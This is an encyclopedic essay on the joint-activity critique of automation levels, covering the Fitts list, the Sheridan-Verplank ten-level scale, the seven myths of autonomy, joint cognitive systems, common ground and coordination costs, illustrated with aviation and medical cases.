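# The joint-activity critique of automation levels and the myths of autonomy

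## Levels of automation and the case against them

A level of automation is a step on a scale of how much of a task or decision people leave to a machine, from a person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. Engineers have used such scales since the late 1970s, first for underwater vehicles and later for aircraft, weapons and cars. The most familiar scale grades cars from 0, where the driver does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. For robots and vehicles, many authors use "level of autonomy" to mean much the same thing.

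A group of psychologists, engineers and roboticists thinks that these scales describe the wrong thing. They start from joint activity, meaning sustained activity in which what each party does depends on what the others do. When a pilot flies with an autopilot, for example, the pilot's next move depends on what the autopilot is about to do, and the autopilot's behaviour depends on the settings the pilot has entered. A scale of levels ranks how much of the flying the autopilot does, but leaves out whether the pilot can see what the autopilot is doing, anticipate its next action and redirect it. The critics hold that these abilities often determine whether a design succeeds.

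### Dividing work between people and machines

The scales grew out of function allocation, an older practice in which a designer divides a job into functions and assigns each one to a person or a machine. Its founding text is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, March 1951), a research plan for the future of American air traffic control written by ten psychologists and edited by Paul Fitts. The report summed up how people compared with the machines of the day in eleven statements, which later writers call the "Fitts list". People were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the right piece of it, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly,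 doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person.

The 1951 report was more careful than that rule. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what kinds of machines engineers would one day build. They also sketched what was in effect a short ladder of automation, with four possible control systems ordered from least to most human involvement: fully automatic control; automatic control with a human monitor; semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions; and control by people with better displays and computers to help them. The second arrangement troubled them most. They reasoned that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an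 emergency without having followed the traffic in the minutes before it, and that watching is one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

Engineers kept using the list but mostly forgot the cautions. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) cites a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. The paper defends the list after decades of complaints that it was static and outdated and ignored the organisation around the operator. An old and more fundamental objection is that, to compare a person with a machine at some task, the designer has to describe the task in terms that fit both. But once somebody can describe a task exactly, an engineer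 can in principle build a machine to do it, so the comparison always ends by removing the person from the task. Fitts himself saw this in 1962, and by then he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou answer that the 1951 list included human abilities, such as judgment, that nobody could then describe mechanically. They also recommend reading the list as a scientific theory of what designers have automated rather than as a procedure. Read that way, it does rather well, since routine work has gone to machines while people have kept diagnosis and planning. They concede that some of the eleven statements have aged, because computers now learn general rules from examples. Their defence is fair as far as it goes, but it supports the list as a description of what engineers usually hand over to machines, while critics of function allocation mainly attack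 it as advice about what engineers should hand over.

### The ten-level scale

The Fitts list assigns each function wholly to either a human or a machine. Remote control of underwater vehicles was hard to fit into this scheme. An operator on a ship might order a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, watch it work, and take back control if the nut jammed. This arrangement is neither fully manual nor fully automatic.

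Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels for such cases in a 188-page report on vehicles of this kind. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the short form that later writers usually reproduce, here in paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does |
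|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
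| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose two aircraft are on converging paths and a controller has to turn one of them. At level 3 the computer shows her a few safe headings. At level 5 it proposes one and sends it to the aircraft if she agrees. At level 6 it sends the heading unless she objects within, say, ten seconds. At level 7 it orders the turn and then tells her. The lower levels differ in how many options the computer offers, the middle ones in whether the controller can stop it, and the upper ones in how much it tells her afterwards.

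A scale appeals partly because it replaces a yes-or-no question with a graded one. Pilots and controllers had argued for years about whether the operator should stay "in the loop". An article for air traffic controllers on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, used the ten levels to recast this argument as a choice of level, and placed the decision aids then reaching controllers' workstations somewhere between levels 2 and 5.

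Parasuraman and his co-authors also refined the idea by distinguishing four stages of work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and letting each have its own level. A collision-warning system might rank high on gathering and analysing information but low on action, because it sounds an alarm and leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot. Not all objections to levels apply equally to the single scale of 1978 and this more flexible version, so critics have to say which they mean.

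### What the critics object to

To place a system on a scale, an engineer divides the job into separate tasks and judges how far the machine has taken over each one. This presumes that machines replace people task by task. The critics reject the belief that the rest of the work stays the same, which they call the substitution myth. Someone now has to set the machine up, monitor it and step in when it reaches its limits. The time, attention and effort this takes make up the coordination cost. The person and the machine also depend on each other in new ways. The critics use the term interdependence for the relationships through which the two manage these dependencies, and a level does not describe them. Two conflict-resolution systems may both be at level 7, for instance, but a controller can work far more easily with one that displays each new heading next to the conflict it resolves than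 with one that adds a line to a log.

Official usage partly supports this reading. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard (FAA, 2003), defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out, and it includes a table of levels. But Parasuraman and colleagues, who restated the ten-level scale, gave as their reason for building a model that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator. Both sides therefore accept much of the critics' premise. They disagree about whether an ordered scale can still guide a designer when automation changes the work around it.

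The critics come from several fields. David Woods, of Ohio State University, and Erik Hollnagel helped found cognitive systems engineering, which studies people and machines as one unit that controls a process, such as a flight or a power station. Gary Klein is a psychologist who studied how firefighters and other experienced people decide under pressure. Robert Hoffman, a psychologist of expertise, worked at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition with Jeffrey Bradshaw, who built software agents, and Matthew Johnson, a roboticist. The group took its account of how partners coordinate from linguistics. Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, had described conversation as a joint activity in which speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

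A 2004 article by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw, Hoffman and Paul Feltovich brought these strands together in a list of ten challenges for making automation a "team player". Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker had already gone further in 2002, arguing that developers should stop asking who does what, the founding question of function allocation, and ask how people and automated systems can get along as a team.

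### The seven myths

In 2013 four members of the group, Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods, put the case to a wider readership in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine read by engineers and artificial intelligence researchers. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, published in the magazine's column on human-centred computing, was prompted by a 2012 report in which a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged the US military to stop debating levels of autonomy. The essay mainly addresses the designers of robots, drones and software agents, with occasional remarks to the sponsors who pay for them and the officials who deploy them.

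The title alludes to the seven deadly sins, which owe the name partly to the way that one sin leads to others. The authors think that false beliefs about autonomy spread in the same manner, and they carry the joke through to the last line, where they hope for "sincere repentance and reformation". In plain words, the beliefs they reject are these:

| Myth | The belief that the authors reject |
|---|---|
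| 1 | Autonomy is a single quantity, of which a machine has more or less |
| 2 | Levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning the development of autonomous systems |
| 3 | Autonomy is a component that engineers can build into a machine |
| 4 | The systems that people call autonomous really are autonomous |
| 5 | A machine that reaches full autonomy no longer needs to collaborate with people |
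| 6 | As machines gain autonomy, they simply stand in for people or multiply what people can do |
| 7 | Full autonomy is possible, and it is always desirable |

The seven myths overlap. The authors treat the second as a close relative of the first, say that the third leads to the fourth, and base the sixth on the substitution myth that Woods and others had named years before. The essay is a compact statement of a research programme and contains no new experiment. It is also somewhat inward-looking, since 14 of its 22 references have at least one of its four authors among their own, and two of the four edited the column it appeared in. This doesn't make the claims wrong, but the evidence for them has to come from the older studies that the essay draws on.

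The joint-activity critics chose the word "myth", and defenders of levels do not accept it. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) revisits the model that Wickens helped to write in 2000 and maintains that a version with some parts simpler and others more elaborate could meet several doubts about its usefulness in design. David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University, had raised those doubts. His paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on how researchers study people and automation, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work outside the joint-activity group, agreed with much of what Kaber had written. They objected on empirical grounds that models derived from theories of human information processing may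 fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so predictions may not match real-life observations.

Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* treats the level of automation as one of several design choices, along with which functions to automate and when, and the level for a given task can change as needs change. This is very different from the fixed level that the second myth seems to describe. De Winter and Dodou instead criticize theories of how people and machines complement each other. They accept that these theories help show designers what to consider, but argue that they are hard to test and do not give an explicit answer to whether a particular function should be automated, which engineers still have to decide.

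## The joint cognitive system as the thing to study

A level of automation describes the machine's part in the work. Critics who find that description too narrow can instead study the joint cognitive system, a concept Hollnagel and Woods proposed in 1983. They treated the people and machines that control a process as one unit, to be judged by what it achieves.

Baxter's handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011) lists the problems that prompted the theory. Computers had made industrial systems more complex. Companies had often introduced the new technology badly, and failures followed, among them the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Existing models were also too simple, representing a person as a device that takes in a signal, processes it and responds.

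In *Cognitive systems engineering: New wine in new bottles* (1983, reprinted 1999), Hollnagel and Woods argued that an engineer cannot understand a system of people and machines by taking it apart mechanically. An operator works with a model of the machine, and the machine also contains an image of the operator, because its design presupposes a certain kind of user. An alarm panel that lights two hundred lamps in a minute, for example, presupposes an operator who can make sense of them that quickly. Hollnagel and Woods thought designers should match this image to how users think as well as to what they can see and reach.

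### Control as the test

The early definition of a cognitive system, quoted in Flach's (2017) *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, still leaned on the psychology of the time. It describes a system that pursues goals, manipulates symbols, uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions, and can view a problem in more than one way. People obviously qualify, machines "potentially" do, and a man-machine system as a whole "definitely" does, so the whole qualifies more clearly than the machine within it.

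Hollnagel and Woods later expanded the theory into two books, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), which sets out the ideas, and *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006), which works through practical cases. The first book no longer mentions symbols in its definition of a cognitive system, which is now one that can change its behaviour in the light of experience so as to reach "anti-entropic ends" (quoted in *Cognitive systems*, Bade's 2008 review of both books for librarians). Entropy here means the drift into disorder. A flight crew works against it by holding altitude while gusts and a shrinking fuel load keep pushing the aircraft off it. Hollnagel (2005) describes this in terms of control, which a joint system has to maintain to do its job in a changing environment.

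Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, reports the 2005 definition of a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system combined with at least one other, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. Two people count, as does a person with a tool, but one person alone does not. This definition includes a cook with a knife, so researchers narrow the field in practice. Baxter says they study cases with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable to its user, or events unfold at a pace the user does not set.

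Woods also insists that the analysis include the work itself. Sanderson describes Woods's triad of agents, artefacts and the outside world with its demands, which an analyst cannot study one at a time and then add together. A display that works well for a crew in cruise may fail them in a storm, even though neither has changed.

Hollnagel and Woods write of "co-agency" rather than interaction. They see person and machine as acting on the process together, whereas the usual picture has two information processors exchanging messages through an interface. They also distinguish two ways a machine can stand between a person and the work. In an embodiment relation, the artefact extends the operator's own abilities, as a steering wheel does for a driver who feels the road through it. In a hermeneutic relation, the artefact interprets the process for the operator, who may then understand it only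 as the display presents it. In their 2005 book, as Bade quotes it, they make the embodiment relation the aim of design and suggest that more sophisticated computers tend to push people towards the hermeneutic one.

### One episode, described twice

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods shows how much depends on the choice of unit of analysis. His example is a hypothetical "computer consultant", a program that offers expert solutions to problems such as diagnosis. A physician starts the program, then collects and types in the data it requests. The program offers a diagnosis with an estimate of its likelihood. She may ask for an explanation before she accepts or overrides the diagnosis.

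A two-component description of the episode treats the program as a diagnostician and the physician as its user. Suppose the builders measure how often the program's diagnoses are correct and find that it does better than most physicians. If physicians ignore it anyway, the builders conclude that they have a separate problem of "user acceptance" and add conveniences such as data-entry forms and automatic reports to win them over. This description accounts for the quality of the diagnoses, but it does little to explain why competent people turn down good advice, beyond saying that they are reluctant.

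Studying the physician and the program as one system shows that the program controls the exchange, while the physician fetches its data and filters out its mistakes. She remains responsible for the patient, but in practice she can only accept or reject the program's answer. Woods calls this a double-bind of responsibility and authority, and expects people to escape it badly. They either find reasons to distrust the program and always reject its answer, or stop judging the answer because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious. Filtering also takes expertise, which the physician may lose if she no longer makes diagnoses herself. The joint system may then do no better than the program alone, and possibly worse, even though every component works as specified.

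Woods quotes a 1984 account of chip design that illustrates the point on a smaller scale. A program wires up a circuit but leaves five wires undone, and the engineer is supposed to finish. The program has placed nearly all the wires, but the engineer does not know why it put them where it did and has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

The consultant is a thought experiment. Woods reports no trial of one and draws his support from similar cases. Researchers had observed the double-bind with simpler decision aids and, in a 1976 evaluation, at a steel-rolling mill where automation had turned operators into supervisors without anyone designing for the new role. Studies from 1980 of people advising university computer users also support his argument. Sessions went better when adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was than when the adviser demanded facts,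 considered them and gave a solution, often to the wrong problem.

### Supervisory control and distributed cognition

The physician who checks a program's diagnoses resembles the operator in supervisory control, who sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it and steps in when necessary. The Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose work Flach summarises, saw that automation was moving people into this role and that automatic controllers would sooner or later meet situations their designers had not foreseen. He wanted interfaces that present the computer's results at the point in the operator's reasoning where they are useful, and in a form that suits that reasoning. Supervisory control is one role a person can have, whereas a joint cognitive system is a unit of study that also covers cases where nobody supervises a machine, such as a surgeon using an instrument or two air traffic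 controllers sharing a sector. The two traditions still overlap a good deal. Rasmussen warned that a designer who guesses the operator's strategy wrongly may leave the operator worse off than before, which is a claim about joint performance.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition is closer still. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) also takes the cockpit as its unit of analysis. Pilots preparing to land need target speeds that depend on the aircraft's weight. They look the speeds up on a card and mark them on the airspeed dial with small movable markers. They can then check the needle against the markers without recalling a number, and Hutchins concludes that the cockpit as a whole does the remembering.

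The two theories lead to different questions about that cockpit. According to Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the core of distributed cognition is the claim that such systems compute, meaning that they create, transform and pass on representations. Hutchins extends the information-processing account of the mind to several people and their instruments, so he follows the speed from the card to the dial. Hollnagel had criticised that account since the 1970s, and a study in his manner would examine whether crew and aircraft keep a safe speed when the weight figure is wrong or the wind shifts. Blomberg also finds in Hutchins a claim that the system literally perceives, remembers and has a form of agency. Hollnagel and Woods are more pragmatic and say only that cognitive systems appear to have a purpose and that it makes sense to describe them that way. Other writers don't always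 keep the two theories apart. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, describes people's use of technology as a joint cognitive system.

### From the unit to the case against levels

The argument against scales rests on the importance of the joint system's performance, which depends on how its parts fit together as well as on how good each part is. A level describes only the machine's share of the work, so a designer cannot use it to predict how well the whole system will perform.

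Woods and the psychologist Robert Sorkin supplied a mechanism for the second premise. They modelled an automatic monitor and a human operator as two decision makers in series. The monitor raises an alarm, and the operator checks the evidence and decides what to do. Woods reports that the pair can do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor sounds the alarm and on the operator's workload and strategy.

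Suppose, for illustration, that one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and that the operator has time to follow up ten alarms per 1,000 checks and picks them at random. An engineer can set the alarm threshold low or high without changing the monitor's ability to tell faults from normal readings.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that set off the alarm | 99% | 81% |
| Normal readings that set off the alarm | 5% | 0.1% |
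| Alarms per 1,000 checks | about 51 | about 2 |
| Faults that the operator finds | about 19% | 81% |

At the low threshold, the monitor misses almost no faults, but the operator spends the available time on false alarms, so the joint system misses four faults in five. Both designs have the same level of automation, because in each the machine warns and the person decides.

The critics apply this reasoning to autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues endorse the Defense Science Board's description of it as "a capability of the larger system". Under Woods's first law of cooperative systems, which Bade quotes from the 2006 book, two parties are not cooperating if either one does all the work. Neither end point of the Sheridan scale is therefore cooperation, since the human does all the work at level 1 and the computer does it all at level 10.

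Critics sometimes overstate what this shows. A level may not be enough to predict joint performance but still help predict it. The ten-level scale also covers part of how the human and machine work together, since levels 6 to 9 include vetoes and reporting. To show that levels are useless, critics would need evidence that results differ about as much between designs at the same level as between designs at different levels. Joint cognitive systems theory gives a reason to expect large differences within a level, but it doesn't measure them.

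### Boundaries, parts and responsibility

A joint system has no natural boundary. The pilots and the autopilot form one, but so do the pilots, the autopilot and the air traffic controllers, or the whole airline. Hutchins puts the boundary where the density of interaction drops sharply, though Blomberg cites Mark Perry, a writer on distributed cognition, who would treat such boundaries as "artificially defined". In joint cognitive systems theory, the boundary follows from the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis, and Baxter asks only that the analyst state it explicitly.

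That is an adequate reply for a single study, since engineers in any field choose what to include in a model. It is weaker for comparing designs, because an analyst who can redraw the boundary can make a poor result look better by counting a controller's timely warning as part of the system. The comparison is meaningful only if the boundary is fixed first. People can also disagree about the system's purpose. Bade quotes the 2005 book as saying that a joint system's purpose is often that of its human part, although organisations may have purposes of their own. An airline that wants to save fuel and a crew that wants a reserve would score the same flight differently.

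A second objection is that component measures often work. If a machine on a packing line seals 99.9% of boxes correctly and a person reloads it twice an hour, you can forecast the day's output without a theory of joint systems. Hollnagel grants much of this. In *The Human in Control*, he accepts that judging people and technology against a specification may be reasonable when engineers can specify a system completely. He rejects this approach for underspecified systems, which he thinks include most systems of people and technology. This limits the theory to work in which conditions vary and people have to adapt, which excludes a good deal of ordinary automation.

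The alarm example raises a harder version of the same objection. The table predicts the joint result from the monitor's error rates, the operator's available time and a rule for combining them, all of which can be measured. Woods is right that performance is not the sum of the parts, but here it is still a function of them, though it cannot be predicted from the machine alone. The theory's stronger claim, that an analyst cannot separate agents, artefacts and world at all, needs cases where the operator's own behaviour changes with the design. The double-bind is such a case. The physician's willingness to judge depends on the program she works with, so an engineer who measured her skill without it would get the wrong number.

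The remaining objection is that courts, employers and patients need a person or a company to answer for a mistake, and a joint system can't be sued or dismissed. The critics do not dispute this. Bradshaw and colleagues write that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to give a machine, and Woods's double-bind depends on the physician having to answer for the outcome. But the critics separate explaining a failure from assigning responsibility for it. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, opens with the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and traced the imprecision to systematic factors, which dismissing one observer had not addressed. Investigators of a wrong diagnosis can likewise study physician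 and program together to find out how the error got through. They must still decide whether the physician, the hospital or the software company should answer for it, and the theory offers no rule for that decision.

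## Joint activity, common ground and the cost of coordination

Treating people and machines as one system raises the question of how they coordinate their actions. In *Using language*, the critics' main source on this point, Clark (1996) compares playing a Mozart sonata alone on the piano with playing a Mozart duet with his friend Michael. When he plays alone, he decides when to begin, how fast to go and when to play softly. In the duet, they have to make each of these decisions jointly, because what each does depends on what the other does.

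Suppose Clark plays his part of a duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with his partner, Michael. Someone listening to only Clark's part through earphones might notice no difference, even though he coordinated every action with Michael the second time. Clark calls the solo version an autonomous action and his share of the duet a participatory action, which a person performs only as part of a joint action. The partners in a joint action may do quite different things, as when a driver slows for a pedestrian at a crossing. Similarly, an engineer who records only the machine's share of the work might not be able to tell whether that work was coordinated with a person.

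Partners rely on common ground to coordinate. In an example from Clark, Alan points at a pavement and asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run past. To answer, she needs to know English, see where he is pointing and know which dog he means. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, add that partners need a vast amount of shared information even to begin, and have to update it moment by moment.

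### What partners owe each other

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this account to relay races, road traffic and the coaching of high school football. They count an activity as joint if the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent. Two researchers who write half a paper each and then combine the halves are only working in parallel. Clark (2006), in *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, describes the parties as coordinating to reach what they take to be a common set of goals. Klein and colleagues require less agreement on goals, since they include motorway drivers, who have different destinations and share little beyond a wish not to crash.

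In their account, joint activity rests on an agreement they call the Basic Compact. They illustrate it with a convoy. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who lives near him. Alice has to slow down, avoid weaving through traffic and give up a shorter but more complicated route. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it, he may see her going down side streets, decide she is lost and leave, and Alice may circle back to look for him.

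The compact commits each party to give up some short-term goals for the sake of the joint activity, to look for misunderstandings and repair them, and to tell the others before dropping out. People usually make this agreement without stating it, and they have to keep renewing it. Even strangers make it, as drivers do when they share a road. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn the others that, for the moment, he doesn't consider himself bound by all the usual rules.

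Coordination under the compact has three further requirements:

- **Interpredictability.** Each party has to anticipate what the others will do, including how long it will take and how hard it will be, and has to act in ways that they can anticipate.
- **Common ground.** This includes what the parties knew beforehand, what has happened since they began and what they can see of the current situation. Klein and colleagues stress the work of maintaining it, by briefing people who were absent, adding reminders and watching for signs that somebody has misunderstood.
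- **Directability.** Each party has to be able to change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change.

Partners coordinate in phases, each with an entry, a body of action and an exit. In a relay race, the baton handover is one phase. Exits are often hard because each party needs evidence that the phase is over, just as people waiting for a lift want the button to light up when they press it. Partners therefore signal to each other. They also rely on explicit agreements, general conventions, precedents from earlier in the same job and whatever the situation makes obvious. For example, a surgeon who exposes a particular organ may not need to announce the next step.

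For a signal to work, the recipient has to notice it, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Klein and colleagues, following Clark, describe these steps as a ladder. If a colleague acts on a message, the sender can usually assume that she read it. It is very risky to assume that she understood a message because it was sent.

Good common ground reduces the effort of coordination. The chapter opens with a senior anaesthetist who returns to an operation, glances at the monitor and remarks that the patient's heart is beating fast. The resident replies that this is better than beating slowly. From that short reply, the senior doctor understands that the heart rate had dropped and that the resident's treatment had pushed it too high, whereas an outsider would have needed a much longer explanation.

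### How a storm warning got lost

One of the chapter's cases, from a 1998 study of aviation, is about a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. After take-off, the airline's dispatcher, who had planned the route, noticed a line of thunderstorms across it. He explained the danger to the captain, who agreed to a new route, and the air traffic control centre then handling the flight approved it. The dispatcher then turned back to the about 30 other flights he was looking after.

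When the aircraft passed to the next control centre, the controller there rejected the new route and restored the old one. This controller was concentrating on north–south traffic along the east coast of Florida and lacked complete weather data for the area that worried the captain. The captain accepted the change because he assumed the controller knew about the storms. The old route left the aircraft trapped south of the storms, circling and waiting for a gap. As fuel ran low, the crew flew through the storms to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

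Klein and colleagues find the same sequence in several of their cases and call it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't know that he is supposed to know it, so he doesn't ask, and his silence looks like confirmation. Here the captain assumed the controller had decided with full knowledge of the weather, and the controller had no reason to suspect that any information was missing.

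The case also shows who would have had to tell whom what. The chapter gives no times for the messages, so the last column describes the work each would have involved.

| Message | When | Sent? | Price in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher tells the captain about the storms and proposes a new route | On noticing the storms | Yes | A briefing, while about 30 other flights wait |
| Dispatcher asks the first centre to approve the route | Before the change | Yes | A check and a reply at the centre |
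| Captain tells the second controller why the route had changed | When the controller cancels it | No | A short exchange, for both of them |
| Second controller asks why the route had changed | Before cancelling it | No | The same |
| Captain or second controller tells the dispatcher about the cancellation | Straight afterwards | No | An interruption for somebody with 30 other flights |

The missing messages would have taken little effort to send, but nobody knew they were needed. A rule to guarantee them would therefore have to apply to every change of route on every flight, and nearly all the extra messages would repeat what people already knew.

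Klein and colleagues list four kinds of coordination cost. Synchronisation overhead is time spent waiting for somebody else to finish, as when the dispatcher waited for approval. Communication overhead is the effort of managing a handover. Redirection overhead is effort wasted before everybody has heard about a change of plan. Diagnosis overhead is the extra work of finding the cause of a problem when several parties might have contributed to it. These costs are why a 400-metre relay team uses four runners rather than 24, although 24 would be fresher. A five-year-old who helps with the washing-up creates similar work, because the adult washes less but has to watch the child.

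Klein and colleagues estimate that asking for a receipt for an email takes each person five or ten seconds, so 100 receipts a day would take 8 to 17 minutes of the sender's time and the same amount of the recipients' time. They therefore accept that people often have to assume that others have understood, "just to get anything done". Building common ground beforehand can reduce the number of messages needed later, and sending too few signals makes a breakdown more likely.

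This is a persuasive explanation of particular failures but a weaker guide to how much coordination a team needs. The cases come from incidents that went wrong or nearly did, and the chapter does not count the handovers in which people made the same assumptions and were right. It also doesn't measure coordination costs in a common unit, so a designer can't use it to decide whether another check is worth the interruption.

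### Ten demands on a machine

The breakdown can also happen when one party is a machine. In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Woods, the pilot enters altitude limits into the flight computer for points along the approach to a runway. Then an equipment failure on the ground forces a switch to another runway, and the pilot enters the change. The software deletes the altitude limits, although they still apply. The only sign is that two indications disappear from the displays.

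A human colleague would have kept applying the limits, and the pilots expected the computer to do the same. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood what had happened, 12 understood but could not recover before the aircraft violated a limit, and two recovered in time.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turned the analysis into a list of requirements for the designers of such machines. By "agents" they mean software or robots that act with some independence. The ten requirements fall into four groups:

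| What the machine has to do | Requirements, with their numbers in the article |
|---|---|
| Let people anticipate, see and steer it | Be predictable (3); be directable (4); make its status and intentions obvious (5) |
| Follow what people are doing | Model the other parties' intentions and actions (2); interpret their signals (6) |
| Plan together with people | Negotiate goals (7); support planning as a collaboration (8) |
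| Do its share of the coordinating | Enter into a Basic Compact (1); help to manage attention (9); help to control coordination costs (10) |

The requirements in the top row address a complaint from airline pilots, who sometimes did not know what their flight computers were doing, why, or what they would do next. To make agents directable, Klein and Woods's group favours policies, explicit limits on behaviour that people can change without stopping the system or rewriting its code. Software outside the agent enforces them, so a faulty agent cannot bypass them. A hospital could use a policy to bar a delivery robot from one corridor for an afternoon.

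The requirements in the next two rows are more demanding, and they are in tension with the first. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to it. In 2004 few machines could interpret a partner's signals with any real understanding. Klein and colleagues gave the example of online route planners, which could find the fastest route or avoid motorways but could not find the least confusing route, because that depends on which landmarks the traveller knows. The example is now dated, since a current chatbot can ask the traveller. For planning, the article's model is a program designed by James Allen and George Ferguson that tracks a whole team's progress, looks for failures that are becoming more likely and starts replanning while the work continues.

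The requirement to manage attention is harder to meet than it looks. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without any visible sign that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limits and they have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. A human co-pilot would have mentioned that keeping the aircraft level was taking more and more effort. Designers usually add an alarm, but one with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with signals that pilots feel on the skin, which kept them aware of changes in the automation without interrupting other work.

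Support for the ten requirements is uneven. Cockpit studies support the requirement that machines make their status visible, but the case for negotiating goals rests mainly on an argument from how people cooperate. The article reports no test of a machine built to meet all ten, and it presents the list partly as a research agenda.

### Can a machine be a party to joint activity?

This theory is difficult to apply to machines because its first criterion is that the parties intend to work together. Clark uses "action" only for things a person does intentionally. Conversation also requires each person to have beliefs about what the other believes and intends. When Alan asks Barbara about his dog, he wants her to recognise what he is asking partly by recognising that he intends her to. If an autopilot has no intentions, and no beliefs about the pilot's beliefs, then it and the pilot are not engaged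 in joint action in Clark's sense, and "team player" is a metaphor.

In 2004 William Clancey, an artificial intelligence researcher, argued that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets somebody have a personal project as well as an assigned task. He preferred to call software agents "assistants". Klein and colleagues accept much of this. They write that no automation then existing or on the horizon could enter fully into the compacts that people make, and they refer to a "basic coordinative asymmetry" between people and machines. At best, they write in *Ten Challenges*, an agent might one day be a team member in the way that "a young child or a novice" can be.

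Other critics think the teammate metaphor does harm. Sceptics in human–robot interaction argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption that communication between people is a good model for communication with robots. He thinks many designers never consider an alternative, and that repeated failures have not deterred them. He would rather they built powerful tools and remotely operated devices.

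The prediction that people will reject machine teammates is doubtful. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment with 56 people that varied whether participants shared a team identity with a computer and whether the experimenters told them that they depended on it. People who were told that they depended on the computer readily came to see it as a teammate. But this finding doesn't establish whether the computer took part in any joint activity. It may even strengthen the worry about the teammate metaphor, since people who think of a machine as a colleague may expect it to keep to the altitude limits, as a colleague would.

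Some researchers who study only human interaction also criticise Clark's theory. *Reconsidering Common Ground* describes difficulties in applying it to an exchange between people during an abdominal operation, recorded through an endoscopic camera. Koschmann (2016) argues that the model doesn't adequately explain how each person's understanding takes shape from one turn to the next. These problems are serious for anyone trying to reconstruct what two people understood at a given moment, but they matter less to a designer who only needs to know that understanding can fail and that a display can help repair it.

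Klein and colleagues keep the vocabulary of teamwork because they think it can steer developers away from machines that surprise their users. They also warn against copying human teamwork slavishly, which they compare to insisting that an aeroplane must flap its wings because birds do. The requirements can then be justified without any claim about the machine's mind. A pilot planning a descent needs to know which altitude limits the flight computer will apply, whether or not the computer intends anything. If the computer is about to drop those limits, the designer has good reason to show this clearly.

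This reply works, but if the requirements rest on what the pilot needs, they no longer follow from the theory of joint activity. The theory can still suggest requirements, but each one needs its own evidence that people work better when a machine meets it. Cockpit studies provide some of that evidence for the requirement that a machine's status be visible, but an analogy with a relay race provides none.

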